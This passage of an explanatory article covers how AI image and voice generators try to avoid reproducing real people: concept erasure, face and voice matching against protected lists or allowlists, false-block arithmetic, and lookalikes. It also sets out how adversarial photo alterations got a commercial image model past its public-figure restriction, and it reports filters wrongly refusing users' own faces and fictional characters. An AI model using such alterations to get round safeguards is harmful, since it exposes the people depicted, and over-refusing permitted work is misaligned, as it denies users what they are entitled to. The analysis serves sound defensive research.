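The original and the copy differ only in the face, so the extra term consists of the features that make the face Swift's. The model learns to remove those features as it does other noise.

The researchers trained the model to do this both with the picture's caption and with no text. The training without text was essential. In a parallel experiment on Van Gogh's style, a model trained only with captions still produced the style in 66% of cases when a test bypassed the text. Adding the training without text reduced this to zero. A further training term kept the model's behaviour on the edited copies close to the original model's, so that it could still draw everything else.

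Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew a recognisable Taylor Swift every time a prompt used her name, but never did so after Xiang and colleagues applied VisualErase. They then tried seven ways of recovering her face, and the most successful worked 8% of the time. STEREO, the strongest earlier method tested, blocked all six that relied on text, but the seventh, which used no text, recovered Swift in 94% of cases, compared with 6% for VisualErase. The 8% figure may be too high, because it comes from an automatic celebrity detector and the researchers saw no resemblance to Swift in the images it counted.

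General picture quality barely changed. On 30,000 images of everyday scenes, FID, a standard measure of distance from real photos (lower is better), went from 14.0 to 13.8, compared with 18.3 for STEREO. The match between pictures and captions was almost unchanged.

The results are impressive, but they cover only one very famous woman and a model from 2022. The quality test also used everyday scenes, so it couldn't show whether removing Swift had made the model worse at generating the faces of women who look like her.

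There are theoretical reasons to worry about that. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, proved a lower limit on the damage that erasure does to related concepts:

*γ* ≥ *κ*(1 − *ε*)/*L*

Here *γ* is the average disturbance to other concepts inside the model, and *ε* is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept. The overlap *κ* is the share of the erased concept's internal representation that it shares with other concepts, and *L* measures how sensitive the pictures are to internal changes. If the erasure is perfect, *ε* is 0 and *γ* is at least *κ*/*L*, so doubling the overlap doubles this lower limit. The proof assumes that pictures change smoothly with the model's internal state and that erasing a concept requires shifting that state by some minimum amount.

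Experiments on objects agree with the theory. The model kept 32% of its ability to draw related objects after STEREO erased castles, which overlap little with other things, but only 2% after it erased dogs, which overlap a lot. None of the thirteen methods Wang and colleagues tested averaged both more than 90% removal and more than 80% preservation of related objects.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) argues that removing one person from an image generator can easily affect others because all identities share a strong general idea of a face. The measured damage depends heavily on the removal method. Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT pick the celebrities most similar to each erased one. The ESD method reduced correct drawings of these similar celebrities from 82% to 69%, while MACE caused no loss.

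Removing several people at once is harder. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) retrained only the part of the model that processes the prompt. With one, five or ten celebrities erased, a detector recognised the erased people in fewer than 1% of images. For 100 celebrities who were supposed to stay, the recognition rate was 89.7% after one removal and 82.6% after ten. The same tests exposed a flaw in the usual way of scoring erasure, which counts an image with no detectable face as a success. Up to a third of ESD's pictures of erased celebrities fell into this category, and a generator is less useful if it draws no one when a user asks for a person.

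Other researchers have erased more than ten people, but with less evidence on ordinary image generators. *GRACE* (2026) shows example pictures for up to 50 erased celebrities. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) removed up to 200 identities, but from specialised models that generate faces in 3D. None of these tests comes close to a protected list of thousands of names, and a company would have to change the model again whenever someone new became famous.

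Erasure may not be permanent either. Farashah and colleagues left open whether a model could relearn an erased person from further training on a few pictures of them, and anyone who has downloaded a model can train it further.

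## Matching outputs to people, and the problem of lookalikes

Checking the finished face or voice is the obvious defence against indirect prompts, but it is also the one most likely to block people who have done nothing wrong. If the protected list has 10,000 people, the software has to compare every new face with all of them, and each comparison adds a chance of mistaking a stranger for someone famous.

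The procedure below is the usual one in face recognition, but OpenAI and Google haven't said whether their image filters use it. The arithmetic that follows applies to any filter that tests outputs against a list.

### From a picture to a decision

In the birthday picture, the software first finds the singer's and the brother's faces. It crops them, turns them so that the eyes are level and shrinks them to a standard size. A recognition model then computes an embedding for each face, and the software compares each embedding with every stored one. Checking two faces against 10,000 listed people takes 20,000 comparisons, or more if the list holds several photos of each person. Each comparison needs only a few hundred multiplications, so the search takes a fraction of a second. If the highest score is above the threshold, the filter blocks the picture.

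Some errors happen before the threshold matters. If the software misses a face that is half hidden or turned away, it has nothing to compare and the picture passes. A bad reference photo can cause the opposite error. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) describes a search for people who appear both in a training set and in IJB-C, a widely used face recognition benchmark. In 34.5% of the apparent matches, the training record had no discernible face, such as a blank crop or a severe blur, although only 3.3% of records were of that kind. The embeddings of these pictures lie close to those of many unrelated people, so one blurred photo on a protected list could cause the software to block pictures of many strangers.

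Faces are harder to match in video than in still pictures. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports results for eight recognition systems on synthetic faces, using a scale on which 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than ignoring the comparison. The system that did best on security-camera stills scored 0.115 on them and 0.362 on video. The other seven also did much worse on video.

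For speech, the software has to remove silence and background noise, and separate the speakers if there are several, before it can compute an embedding for each voice. In a live conversation, it must also check for a match while the model is still talking, using only the first few seconds of audio.

### Protected lists and allowlists

The best-documented output check for voices is an allowlist of approved voices. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes this check on GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. The model could produce many voices, and in rare cases during testing it unintentionally imitated the user's. OpenAI trained it to use only a few preset voices, made with voice actors, and added a classifier that checked the audio as it was generated and stopped it if the speaker didn't match the preset voice chosen for that conversation.

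OpenAI's internal tests included clips in other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. The classifier had a recall of 1.0, so it caught every meaningful deviation from the chosen voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one in 25 of the English conversations it flagged had no such deviation. OpenAI acknowledged that it was disconnecting more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

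Perfect recall is impressive, though the test was OpenAI's own and the card doesn't give its size. The precision is harder to interpret because it depends on what share of the test conversations contained a wrong voice. If half did, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly stopped about 4% of the good conversations. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 10,000 went wrong, it would stop more than 400 good ones for each bad one. If wrong voices were rare in the test too, the same precision would mean far fewer false blocks. OpenAI didn't publish the share, so nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to the truth.

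An allowlist is easier to enforce than a protected list mainly because it requires so few comparisons. The GPT-4o classifier had to compare the output with a single voice, of which OpenAI could record as many clean samples as it liked. It didn't need a sample of the person whose voice the model might imitate, so it protected a user's brother as well as it protected a film star. The two kinds of list also turn the same mistake into opposite errors:

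| | Protected list | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people score as a match | False block | Missed likeness |
| Two samples of one person don't match | Missed likeness | False block |
| Samples the company needs | Everyone it protects | Only the approved faces or voices |

Each name added to a protected list creates more false blocks. An imitation may also happen to resemble a voice on an allowlist, and this becomes more likely as voices are added, but a list of only ten gives it few chances to match.

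This only works for products whose users don't mind a small selection. A voice assistant can manage with ten voices, but an image generator limited to ten faces would be useless, as would a cloning service that couldn't accept a new customer's voice.

OpenAI still uses preset voices. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for developers, in May, and the newsletter *Model Drop* lists ten voices for it. ChatGPT moved to a new pair of models in July. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), automated checks monitor what the user says and what the model generates, and can interrupt the model or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. OpenAI also switched off these system-level safeguards and had testers try to get the models to produce impersonations. Early tests found the models "policy-compliant by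 default" on voice cloning and impersonation, so OpenAI concentrated on other risks.

That is encouraging, because it suggests that training now prevents much of what OpenAI once relied on the classifier to catch. But in the new card, OpenAI doesn't give precision or recall for voice matching or say whether the 2024 classifier is still running. The 2024 figures are more than two years old and describe a different model.

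### How a long list multiplies small errors

Let *f* be the false-match rate, the chance that the software scores two different people above the threshold. When it compares a stranger's face with one listed person, the chance of no match is 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no match with any of *N* listed people is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one match, and so of a false block, is therefore

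1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

A filter that compares outputs with a list of 10,000 people, with a false-match rate of one in a million per comparison, would wrongly block about 1% of the strangers it examined. With a rate of one in 10,000, it would block 63% of them.

| False-match rate | 100 people listed | 10,000 people | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
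| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

When the result is small, it is approximately *N* × *f*. A company that makes its list ten times longer therefore needs a false-match rate ten times lower to affect the same number of people.

The figures above are for one face. A wedding scene with 20 visible faces needs 200,000 comparisons, so even if only one comparison in a million produces a false match, the scene has an 18% chance of being wrongly blocked.

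A false match rate of one in a million is realistic for good photographs. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) write in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that modern systems can miss fewer than 1% of true matches at that rate on the kinds of images governments use. The four commercial systems in their experiment did about as well on passport-style photos. That is far better than face recognition could do before deep learning, but a generator's users rarely ask for passport photos. They ask for pictures such as a singer on stage, in profile, under coloured lights. A threshold that gives one false match in a million will miss more true likenesses in pictures like these, and no developer has published how many.

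Published accuracy may also be too optimistic for some systems. *Contamination at the Operating Point* estimates that about 10% of IJB-C still overlapped with the training data after a published procedure for removing duplicates, and argues that such overlap inflates accuracy at strict thresholds by an order of magnitude. The problem may be smaller for a list of celebrities, because training data from the web probably includes many pictures of a famous singer, but it doesn't include the thousands of strangers the model has to tell apart from her.

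Even a 1% false-block rate can produce more wrong blocks than correct ones, because most outputs don't show anyone on the list. Suppose a filter checks each face against 10,000 listed people, with a false-match rate of one in a million per comparison, which is near the best that current systems achieve on good photos. Out of a million images with one face each, suppose 10,000 show listed people and the filter catches 95% of those. It correctly blocks 9,500 images and misses 500. It also wrongly blocks about 1% of the other 990,000, or 9,850, so slightly more than half of its blocks are mistakes. With a false-match rate of one in 10,000 per comparison, it would wrongly block about 626,000 images.

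The share of blocks that are mistakes depends heavily on how often people ask for celebrities. If only one image in a thousand shows a listed person, about nine blocks in ten are mistakes.

Misses add up in much the same way, and someone who wants to embarrass a singer needs only one picture. Each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past a filter that catches 95% of likenesses. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. Cutting the miss rate to 1% still leaves a 39% chance over fifty attempts.

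So a per-image miss rate is a poor measure of protection against a persistent user. Providers can respond to persistence by counting blocked attempts and acting against the account. OpenAI does this for biological misuse of its image generator, sometimes suspending accounts that show a continuing pattern. This is riskier for likeness if half of the blocks are mistakes, because it would also punish people who keep trying to make a picture of themselves.

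### Twins, relatives and unrelated doubles

Some people look like nobody on the list, while others look so much like one listed person that the software will confuse the two in almost every picture. The formula doesn't account for this difference because it treats every comparison as a separate draw with the same small chance of error.

Suppose the average false-match rate is one in 10,000, but 90% of strangers never match anyone and the remaining 10% have a rate of one in 1,000. Checking against a list of 10,000 people would block nearly everyone in the second group and nobody in the first. The overall false-block rate would be about 10%, compared with the 63% the simple formula gives for the same average. Uneven risk lowers the overall rate, but the same people get blocked repeatedly.

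Identical twins are the extreme case. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2022 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests of face recognition. NIST set each system's threshold so that it would confuse one in 10,000 pairs of people who weren't twins. At that threshold, most systems accepted one identical twin as the other 98 to 99% of the time, and the best did so 47.5% of the time.

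Zang and colleagues built a newer test from photos of 80 pairs of celebrity twins. Current recognition models correctly judged whether two pictures showed the same twin a little over 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 43 of the pairs, a mole, freckle or other mark distinguishes one twin from the other, but the models did not use these marks. This may be partly because the models take in faces at 112 by 112 pixels, so a small mole covers only a pixel or two.

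Only three or four births in a thousand produce identical twins, so few protected people have an identical twin, but more have other relatives who look like them. The NIST report found that the systems also couldn't reliably tell apart fraternal twins of the same sex, who are genetically no closer than other siblings. A system may therefore also mistake a singer's sister of about the same age for the singer.

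Face recognition systems can also match unrelated people. In *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities* (Cell Reports, 2022), Joshi, Rigau and colleagues tested 32 pairs of lookalikes whom the photographer François Brunelle had found around the world. All three of their face recognition systems matched 16 of the pairs. That is a very high share for unrelated people, but Brunelle had spent years looking for people who resembled each other, so it isn't an estimate of how common such pairs are. An earlier study that Zang and colleagues review used a similarity measure based on twins and concluded that lookalikes were "quite rare" in its datasets.

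Both findings can be true. The chance that a given person looks just like a given singer is tiny, but a popular generator compares pictures of millions of people with thousands of celebrities. Edakoth and colleagues had photos of just 2,087 people, but those people form more than two million pairs. At a false-match rate of one in a million, about two of those pairs would be mistaken for the same person.

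The risk also differs between demographic groups. In 2019, NIST reported that false-match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times higher than for white faces, depending on the system. Systems have improved since then, so those ratios shouldn't be applied to a current product, but they show that an average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the usual false-match rate is one in a million, but within one group it is one in 10,000, and 1,000 of the 10,000 listed people belong to that group. A stranger from the group faces a false-block rate of about 10%, compared with 1% for everyone else.

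Generated faces complicate matching further because they aren't a random sample of human faces. The synthetic faces in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* resembled each other far more than real ones do, with each face's similarity to its nearest neighbour between 0.85 and 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 among real people. Commercial generators may produce more varied faces than that dataset contains. But if a generator often produces the same few faces and one of them happens to resemble a celebrity's, a filter will block large numbers of pictures that aren't meant to show any particular person. A false-match rate measured on real strangers wouldn't predict this.

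### Soundalikes and the "Sky" dispute

Voices are harder to tell apart than faces. Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020), in *ECAPA-TDNN*, tested what was then a leading speaker recognition model on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews. The equal error rate was 1.12% on pairs of recordings drawn from the whole collection and 2.12% on pairs where the speakers had the same sex and nationality. Newer models do better, but the second figure is more relevant to soundalikes, who are usually of the same sex and nationality.

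An error rate of 1% per comparison is too high for a long protected list. By the formula above, a stranger's voice would have a 63% chance of matching someone on a list of only 100 people. A company could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more imitations. This is another reason to prefer preset voices where the product allows it.

Even an allowlist of approved voices can include one that sounds to listeners like someone else's. In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew "Sky", one of ChatGPT's preset voices, after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded "eerily similar" to her own. Johansson said she had turned down an offer from OpenAI to voice the product. OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural speaking voice of a different professional actress and that the company had never meant to imitate Johansson.

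The American broadcaster NPR then asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with about 600 actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others were. That supports her complaint, though the remaining 2% is about a dozen women. The laboratory's software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer than Johansson.

A filter with an allowlist would have passed Sky every time, because Sky was an approved voice. A filter with Johansson on a protected list could have blocked Sky, but only with a threshold low enough to also block several other working actresses, including the one who recorded it. Neither result would settle the dispute, because Johansson's case rested partly on facts that no embedding contains. She had declined OpenAI's offer, and she had voiced an AI system in the film *Her*, which OpenAI's chief executive seemed to allude to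 when the company presented the new voices.

It would be unfair to stop an actress from selling her own voice because it resembles a more famous actress's, or to let a company hire a soundalike after the star has refused. Software can detect that two voices are similar, but a person has to decide which of these situations applies.

### Blocked for looking like someone

OpenAI's admission about conversations in other languages is one of the few times a developer has documented over-blocking by its own identity filter. For images and video, most of the evidence comes from anecdotal complaints on Google's developer forums. People whose requests go through don't post about it, and readers usually can't see the picture in question.

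The complaints are consistent with the arithmetic. In *Critical Bug*, a thread about Google's video tool Flow, several paying customers wrote that a filter for "prominent people" had blocked their fictional characters. Others couldn't use avatars of themselves. One had used an avatar without trouble until every video containing it began to fail, and commented, "who knew I was a prominent person!" If a face is too similar to one on a list, we would expect the filter to block it every time. A new list or a lower threshold could explain the sudden change, but so could an ordinary bug. Another customer complained that they couldn't make videos of historical figures, which may be the filter working as Google intended.

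Some of the reports include a support code, and Google's guidelines for Veo, its video model, explain what the codes mean. In *Request Allowlist Access for Veo 3.1*, a company wrote that Veo had rejected photos of its own founder, who had agreed to their use. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer had asked for a close-up of a determined man named John Smith in a suit. The codes in both reports belong to the "Celebrity" category. They are better evidence than a user's guess about which filter was responsible, but they don't prove a mistaken match. Google's description of the category also covers projects that Google hasn't approved for the feature, so the founder's photos may have been rejected because the company lacked approval. There have been several well-known John Smiths, so the name alone could have triggered a block.

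A description can apparently also be enough to trigger a block. *Request for Allowlist*, a developer's post, reports false blocks on a character with pastel hair, bold brows and trendy streetwear, a description that would fit many pop stars and students.

Sometimes a company's filter rejects a face that its own generator invented. In *celebrity or their likenesses*, a user created a picture of a sports reporter with one of Google's image models, and Veo then refused to animate it as a celebrity likeness. In *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, another user uploaded a photo of a friend taken from behind and had Google's software turn her around and make up a face. The user thought the result looked like Jennifer Lawrence, and for a while the system refused to edit it further.

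A reply in that thread suggested that the training data may contain many pictures of celebrities, so a request for a generic beautiful woman often produces a face that resembles a famous actress, which triggers the filter. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the finding that synthetic faces cluster. The user's own test is weaker evidence because the user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether the faces looked like anyone famous, and such a question encourages it to name someone.

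If the explanation is right, some of these blocks are correct. A face that the generator has copied from Jennifer Lawrence is still her likeness, and fans might well recognise her. The user didn't mean to depict her, but the filter protects her whatever the user intended. The user complained that the generator shouldn't make such faces in the first place, which seems fair. A developer could reduce this kind of block without changing the threshold by training the generator to produce more varied faces, which would help both the actress and the user.

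### Human review, appeals and second checks

A person could review each blocked image before the decision becomes final. In the example above, the filter blocked 19,350 images out of a million, and reviewing them at a minute each would take more than 320 hours. The reviewers would also be employees looking at pictures that users may have thought were private. A person could not review a live voice in time, because GPT-4o answered in about a third of a second on average.

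Reviewers are also worst at catching the kind of wrong matches that a long list of names produces. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces and had them judge whether each pair showed the same person. Most pairs showed different people whom one of four commercial systems had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught some of these errors, but fewer of those that had passed stricter thresholds. That makes sense, because the strictest threshold leaves only the people who look most alike. A company with 10,000 names on its list has to use a strict threshold, so its reviewers would see mainly these hard cases.

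Results will probably be better in practice. Edakoth and colleagues deliberately chose the most similar pairs in each range, so their figures are close to a lower bound. Their volunteers also didn't know the people in the photos, and a moderator who has watched an actor for years would do better. Reviewers can also use tattoos, scars and other features that recognition software may ignore. In an older experiment that Zang and colleagues describe, 25 people with unlimited time told identical twins apart with an average accuracy of 93%, often using moles, scars and freckles.

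Appeals take less of reviewers' time than checking everything, because reviewers see only the cases where someone objects. In its error messages, Google invites users to send feedback, and customers can apply for approval of a whole project. But someone who appeals by saying the face is their own has to prove it, usually with an identity document or a live video, which means handing over more personal data because the system wrongly matched their face to someone else's. Many will give up, as some users in the Flow thread did when they cancelled or downgraded their subscriptions.

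Suppose a singer's double wins her appeal by proving who she is, and the company exempts her face on her account. The software still can't tell the two women apart, so her account can now produce pictures of the singer. The company could limit the exemption to pictures based on photos the double has verified, or watch the account more closely, but it can't give her full use of her own face without weakening the singer's protection.

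The last remedy is a second automatic check. If two recognition models each had a false-match rate of one in 10,000 and their errors were independent, requiring both to match before blocking an output would cut the rate to one in 100 million. With 10,000 people on the list, the false-block rate would fall from 63% to 0.01%. The filter would also miss more true likenesses. If each model caught 95% of them, both would match on about 90%, and the number missed in the earlier example would rise from 500 to 975.

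The errors aren't independent, though, because different models tend to mistake the same people for each other. All three systems in the Cell Reports study wrongly matched the same 16 pairs. The experiment by Edakoth and colleagues suggests the same thing. They took the three most similar pairs of different people from the strictest range for each of four commercial systems, and three of the pairs in those 12 selections appeared for two systems each. There were more than two million pairs to choose from, so that overlap would almost never happen by chance. A second face recognition model will remove many accidental matches, such as those caused by a blurred photo, but far fewer matches between people who really look alike.

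A check that uses different information should help more. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, which covered prohibited content in general, the prompt check caught most of the violating pictures that the image check had missed. Either check can block an image in that design, which reduces misses but adds the false blocks of both. To protect lookalikes, a company would instead want to give a face match less weight when nothing in the request, the upload or the account pointed to the celebrity. That would avoid blocking most lookalikes, but it would also let through more of the likenesses that users get by describing someone, which the output check is meant to catch.

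## Altered images and recordings that recognition systems misread

A filter that gives less weight to a face match when the upload shows nobody famous works only if it reads the upload correctly. Someone can prevent that with an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image or recording computed to make a recognition model misread it. People can still recognise a singer in the altered photo, but the software no longer matches her face to the one on the protected list. Researchers had demonstrated such attacks on face recognition by 2016, and there is still no reliable defence.

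### Why a small change can mislead a model

A recognition model that takes in faces at 112 by 112 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, receives 37,632 numbers. Suppose a barely visible change to any one of them can move the singer's similarity score by 0.00001. Random changes of that size typically move the score by a total of only about 0.002, because about half raise it and half lower it. But if every change lowers the score, together they lower it by 0.38. The picture that scored 0.96 against the singer's reference photo in the earlier example would then score 0.58, well below the threshold of 0.75.

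When the changes are small, real models behave enough like simple sums for the same thing to happen. A person still sees the same eyes, nose and mouth because no single pixel has changed much.

Keeping the filter secret offers limited protection. Developers train many recognition models on similar pictures for similar tasks, so the models rely on many of the same patterns, and an alteration that misleads one often misleads others. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, call this transferability. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a study from ETH Zurich, misled several commercial AI models without access to their inner workings. They suggest that the alterations transfer well because they act on general visual concepts that many models share.

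### Hiding a person and imitating another

An attacker can alter a picture to hide the person in it, so that the software fails to recognise them, or to imitate someone else, so that the software recognises a particular person the attacker has chosen. Kilany and Mahfouz note that attacks with a chosen target are harder. To hide the singer, an alteration only has to move her embedding far enough from that of her reference photo, in any direction, but to pass her off as a particular actress, it has to bring the embedding close to one specific point.

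Zhang and colleagues altered photos of ten very famous people to try to make each person pass for each of the other nine, then asked four AI models who was in the 90 resulting pictures. The models failed to recognise the real person in 84 to 96% of cases, but named the intended other person in only 22 to 54%. These were general models that answer questions about pictures, not dedicated face recognition software. That makes the result quite relevant to generators, since OpenAI describes its image monitor as a model that reasons about policies.

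Hiding, the easier of the two, is enough to get past a protected list, because the altered photo only has to avoid matching anyone on it. By the earlier arithmetic, a face with no special resemblance to anyone has only about a 1% chance of matching one of 10,000 listed people, so an embedding that is no longer close to the singer's will rarely be close to another listed person's. Getting past an allowlist requires imitation, because any face or voice that doesn't match an approved one stays blocked. This is a second advantage of allowlists, which also need fewer comparisons.

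Much of the evidence on hiding comes from research meant to help people alter their own photos before posting them, so that face search engines can't index them. Published methods report success rates above 90%, but Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that most of the recent tests gave the recognition model the whole photo or a rough crop. When the researchers prepared the same photos as a deployed system would, one method's success rate fell from 54.8% to 24.3%, while that of another, from their own earlier work, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. Both rates fell more on three newer recognition models. Some laboratory results on hiding are therefore much too high for real systems, but altered photos can still evade them.

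Thresholds also distort the comparison between hiding and imitation. Many papers reuse four thresholds from 2021 that are meant to wrongly match 1% of pairs of different people. On whole photos, Parlayıcı and colleagues found that these thresholds wrongly matched 2.3% to 5.4% of such pairs. A threshold that is too low makes hiding look harder than it is and imitation look easier. Correcting the thresholds more than halved two published results on imitation.

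If a singer alters her own photos to keep them out of face search and a stranger later uploads one to a generator, the same alterations may prevent the upload check from recognising her.

### What an outsider controls

A user of a hosted generator controls the request and any upload, so they can describe a singer without naming her or attach an altered photo. But the company's model generates the finished picture on the company's servers, where the company can check it before the user can change it.

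Starting with one photo of each of ten public figures, Zhang and colleagues made ten altered versions of each photo. They then asked a commercial image model for a new picture of the person smoking a cigar by a pool. The model has a restriction on public figures. It refused every request that came with an unaltered photo but accepted 86 of the 100 that came with an altered one.

The researchers then inspected a random 15% of the results. Most of these pictures showed the public figure exactly, and the others showed someone who merely resembled them. The researchers suggest that the decision to accept a request depends on the upload's embedding, while the part of the model that draws the picture follows the visible content, which the alteration hardly changed.

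That is a problem for upload checks, but a working output check could still catch a finished picture that plainly shows a public figure. The service delivered these pictures anyway, so either it didn't run a likeness check on them or the check missed them. The study doesn't show which. Training the model to refuse more firmly probably wouldn't have helped, because it already refused public figures reliably when it recognised them.

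The main likeness check should therefore examine the output. An upload check is still useful because it stops ordinary photos of famous people before the company uses computing power to generate a picture. It also gives the company a result to compare with the output check. If the output matches a famous actor but the uploaded photo matched nobody, someone may have altered the photo. A double's own photo should normally match both times. The generator may also have drifted towards a celebrity's face, as some of Google's customers suspected, so a disagreement is a reason to look more closely, not proof of an attack. It does suggest that a company shouldn't be more lenient about an output because the uploaded face matched nobody.

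This reasoning has limits. The user can try again with another photo, and learns each time whether it got through. Anyone can also alter a picture after it leaves the service and before posting it elsewhere, so a social network that scans for likenesses has the same problem as a generator's upload check. Redrawing a picture probably destroys most of a finely computed alteration, but no published test of a commercial service has measured how often an output check then recognises the person.

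### Training on altered pictures

The best-studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered pictures, with the correct answers, to a model's training data. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled results for 186 image classifiers trained this way. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photos of objects and animals, the 30 models tested correctly classified an average of 46.7% of altered pictures and 73.1% of unaltered ones. The 73.1% is 8.5 percentage points below the average for ordinary models of the same design.

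Sorting pictures into categories is a different task from matching faces. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) covers a closer task, recognising a place from a photo by finding the most similar picture in a database. Without hardening, the two models tested scored zero under attack. A new training method raised their scores to 47% and 55%, while lowering their scores on ordinary photos by less than 5 points. Standard adversarial training achieved higher scores under attack only when it lowered scores on ordinary photos by 13 to 14 points.

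Hardening a model against altered inputs can make it less accurate on unaltered ones, but this loss is shrinking. In a retrieval test on unaltered data in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), standard hardening cut the share of correct first results from 86.0% to 78.3%, while a newer method cut it only to 83.6%. But *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that hardened versions of a widely used vision-language model did worse than the ordinary version in most tests with natural variation. A similar loss would hurt an identity filter, which mostly processes unaltered pictures and already has trouble recognising a singer in profile under coloured lights.

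None of these tests involved faces or the very low false-match rates needed for a long list of protected people. Kilany and Mahfouz add that training mainly protects a model against the kinds of alteration it was trained on.

### Cleaning and detection

Another approach leaves the recognition model alone and cleans each upload before the model reads it. For speech, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, give unusually complete figures. Speaker verification means deciding whether a recording is in the voice of a claimed person. Their cleaner adds noise to the recording, and a small model learns which noise will disrupt an alteration without spoiling the voice. These are equal error rates for one verification system under one type of attack:

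| Cleaning | Unaltered recordings | Altered recordings | Altered by someone who knows the cleaning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | not applicable |
| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| Random noise, then noise removal | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

An error rate of 69% is worse than guessing, so any of these methods is a large improvement. Plain random noise takes the least computation and has the lowest error rate on altered recordings, until the attacker takes it into account. The one-step learned version adds about five errors of each kind per thousand comparisons of unaltered speech, and takes about 0.14 seconds to process ten seconds of speech.

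All of these attacks were meant to imitate a chosen speaker, since Bai and colleagues were considering intruders who want access to someone else's account. The speech-spoofing competition ASVspoof 5 also included adversarial attacks. A protected list of voices would need to be tested on recordings altered to hide the speaker, and these figures don't cover that.

Image cleaning also works much less well when the attacker knows about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two lightweight methods on pictures from shopping pages that AI agents had to read. With either method, accuracy under attack was about 40% when the attacker didn't know about the cleaning, but it was only 8% and 12% when the attacker did. The test used only 60 pages, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. The usual compute-intensive method adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion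 model. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), attacks that take this method into account have broken it too.

Zhang and colleagues recount how researchers defeated ten detection methods in one early study, seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and all thirteen defences tested in a later evaluation. A company has good reason to distrust any figure from a test in which the attacker didn't know about the defence.

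Cleaning can also help to detect alterations. If a recording's similarity score changes a lot when the software cleans it, someone has probably altered it. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered recordings, Bai and colleagues caught 96.6% of the altered ones. If only one upload in 10,000 were altered, however, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms for each alteration it caught. A company couldn't sensibly block every flagged upload, but it could clean those uploads and leave the rest unchanged, which Kilany and Mahfouz describe as a way to avoid harming genuine images.

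Altered pictures may also be detectable. When Zhang and colleagues showed three commercial models an original photo and its altered version side by side, the models described two different people. But when asked which picture had been manipulated, all three chose correctly, because the alteration had left visible noise. The researchers had made little effort to hide that noise, however, so a more careful attacker might leave less.

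### Several recognisers and a second look

A filter could also run several recognition models and block a picture if any of them finds a match. This works only if the models fail on different pictures. *DRIFT* (2025) describes filters deliberately trained to respond differently from one another, and alterations made against one mostly failed against the rest. However, that test used image classifiers, and each alteration targeted a single filter. Ordinary models from different companies are much less independent, as the ETH Zurich results show. Searching the web for the uploaded photo isn't an independent check either, because Zhang and colleagues found that their alterations also misled reverse image search. Blocking on any match also means that one model's false match is enough to block a picture, so a singer's double would be wrongly blocked more often.

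An output check has the advantage of examining the generated image rather than the altered input. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the image check caught most of what the prompt check had missed, but that result covers prohibited content in general, not altered photos of real people.

Each extra layer of blocking also wrongly refuses some acceptable requests. When OpenAI (2025) tested GPT-4o's image generator with automated attacks, prompt and output blocking together allowed unsafe results in 3.1% of the tests and wrongly refused 10.1% of acceptable requests. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well lowered the rate of unsafe results to 2.5% but raised the rate of wrongful refusals to 17.0%.

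No developer has published how often its output filter recognises a real person after an altered upload gets past the earlier checks, or how many harmless pictures that filter blocks. Outsiders can't easily measure these figures either, since a refusal rarely reveals which check caused it. Their results also go out of date quickly. The ETH Zurich tests date from the spring of 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, two versions after the one that was new then.

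## What speech-spoofing competitions measured

Developers of generators publish little about how often their filters fail, but researchers who study fake voices have been testing detectors in public for more than a decade. They run competitions in which teams from universities and companies test their detectors on the same recordings. The best known is ASVspoof (ASV stands for automatic speaker verification), first held in 2015.

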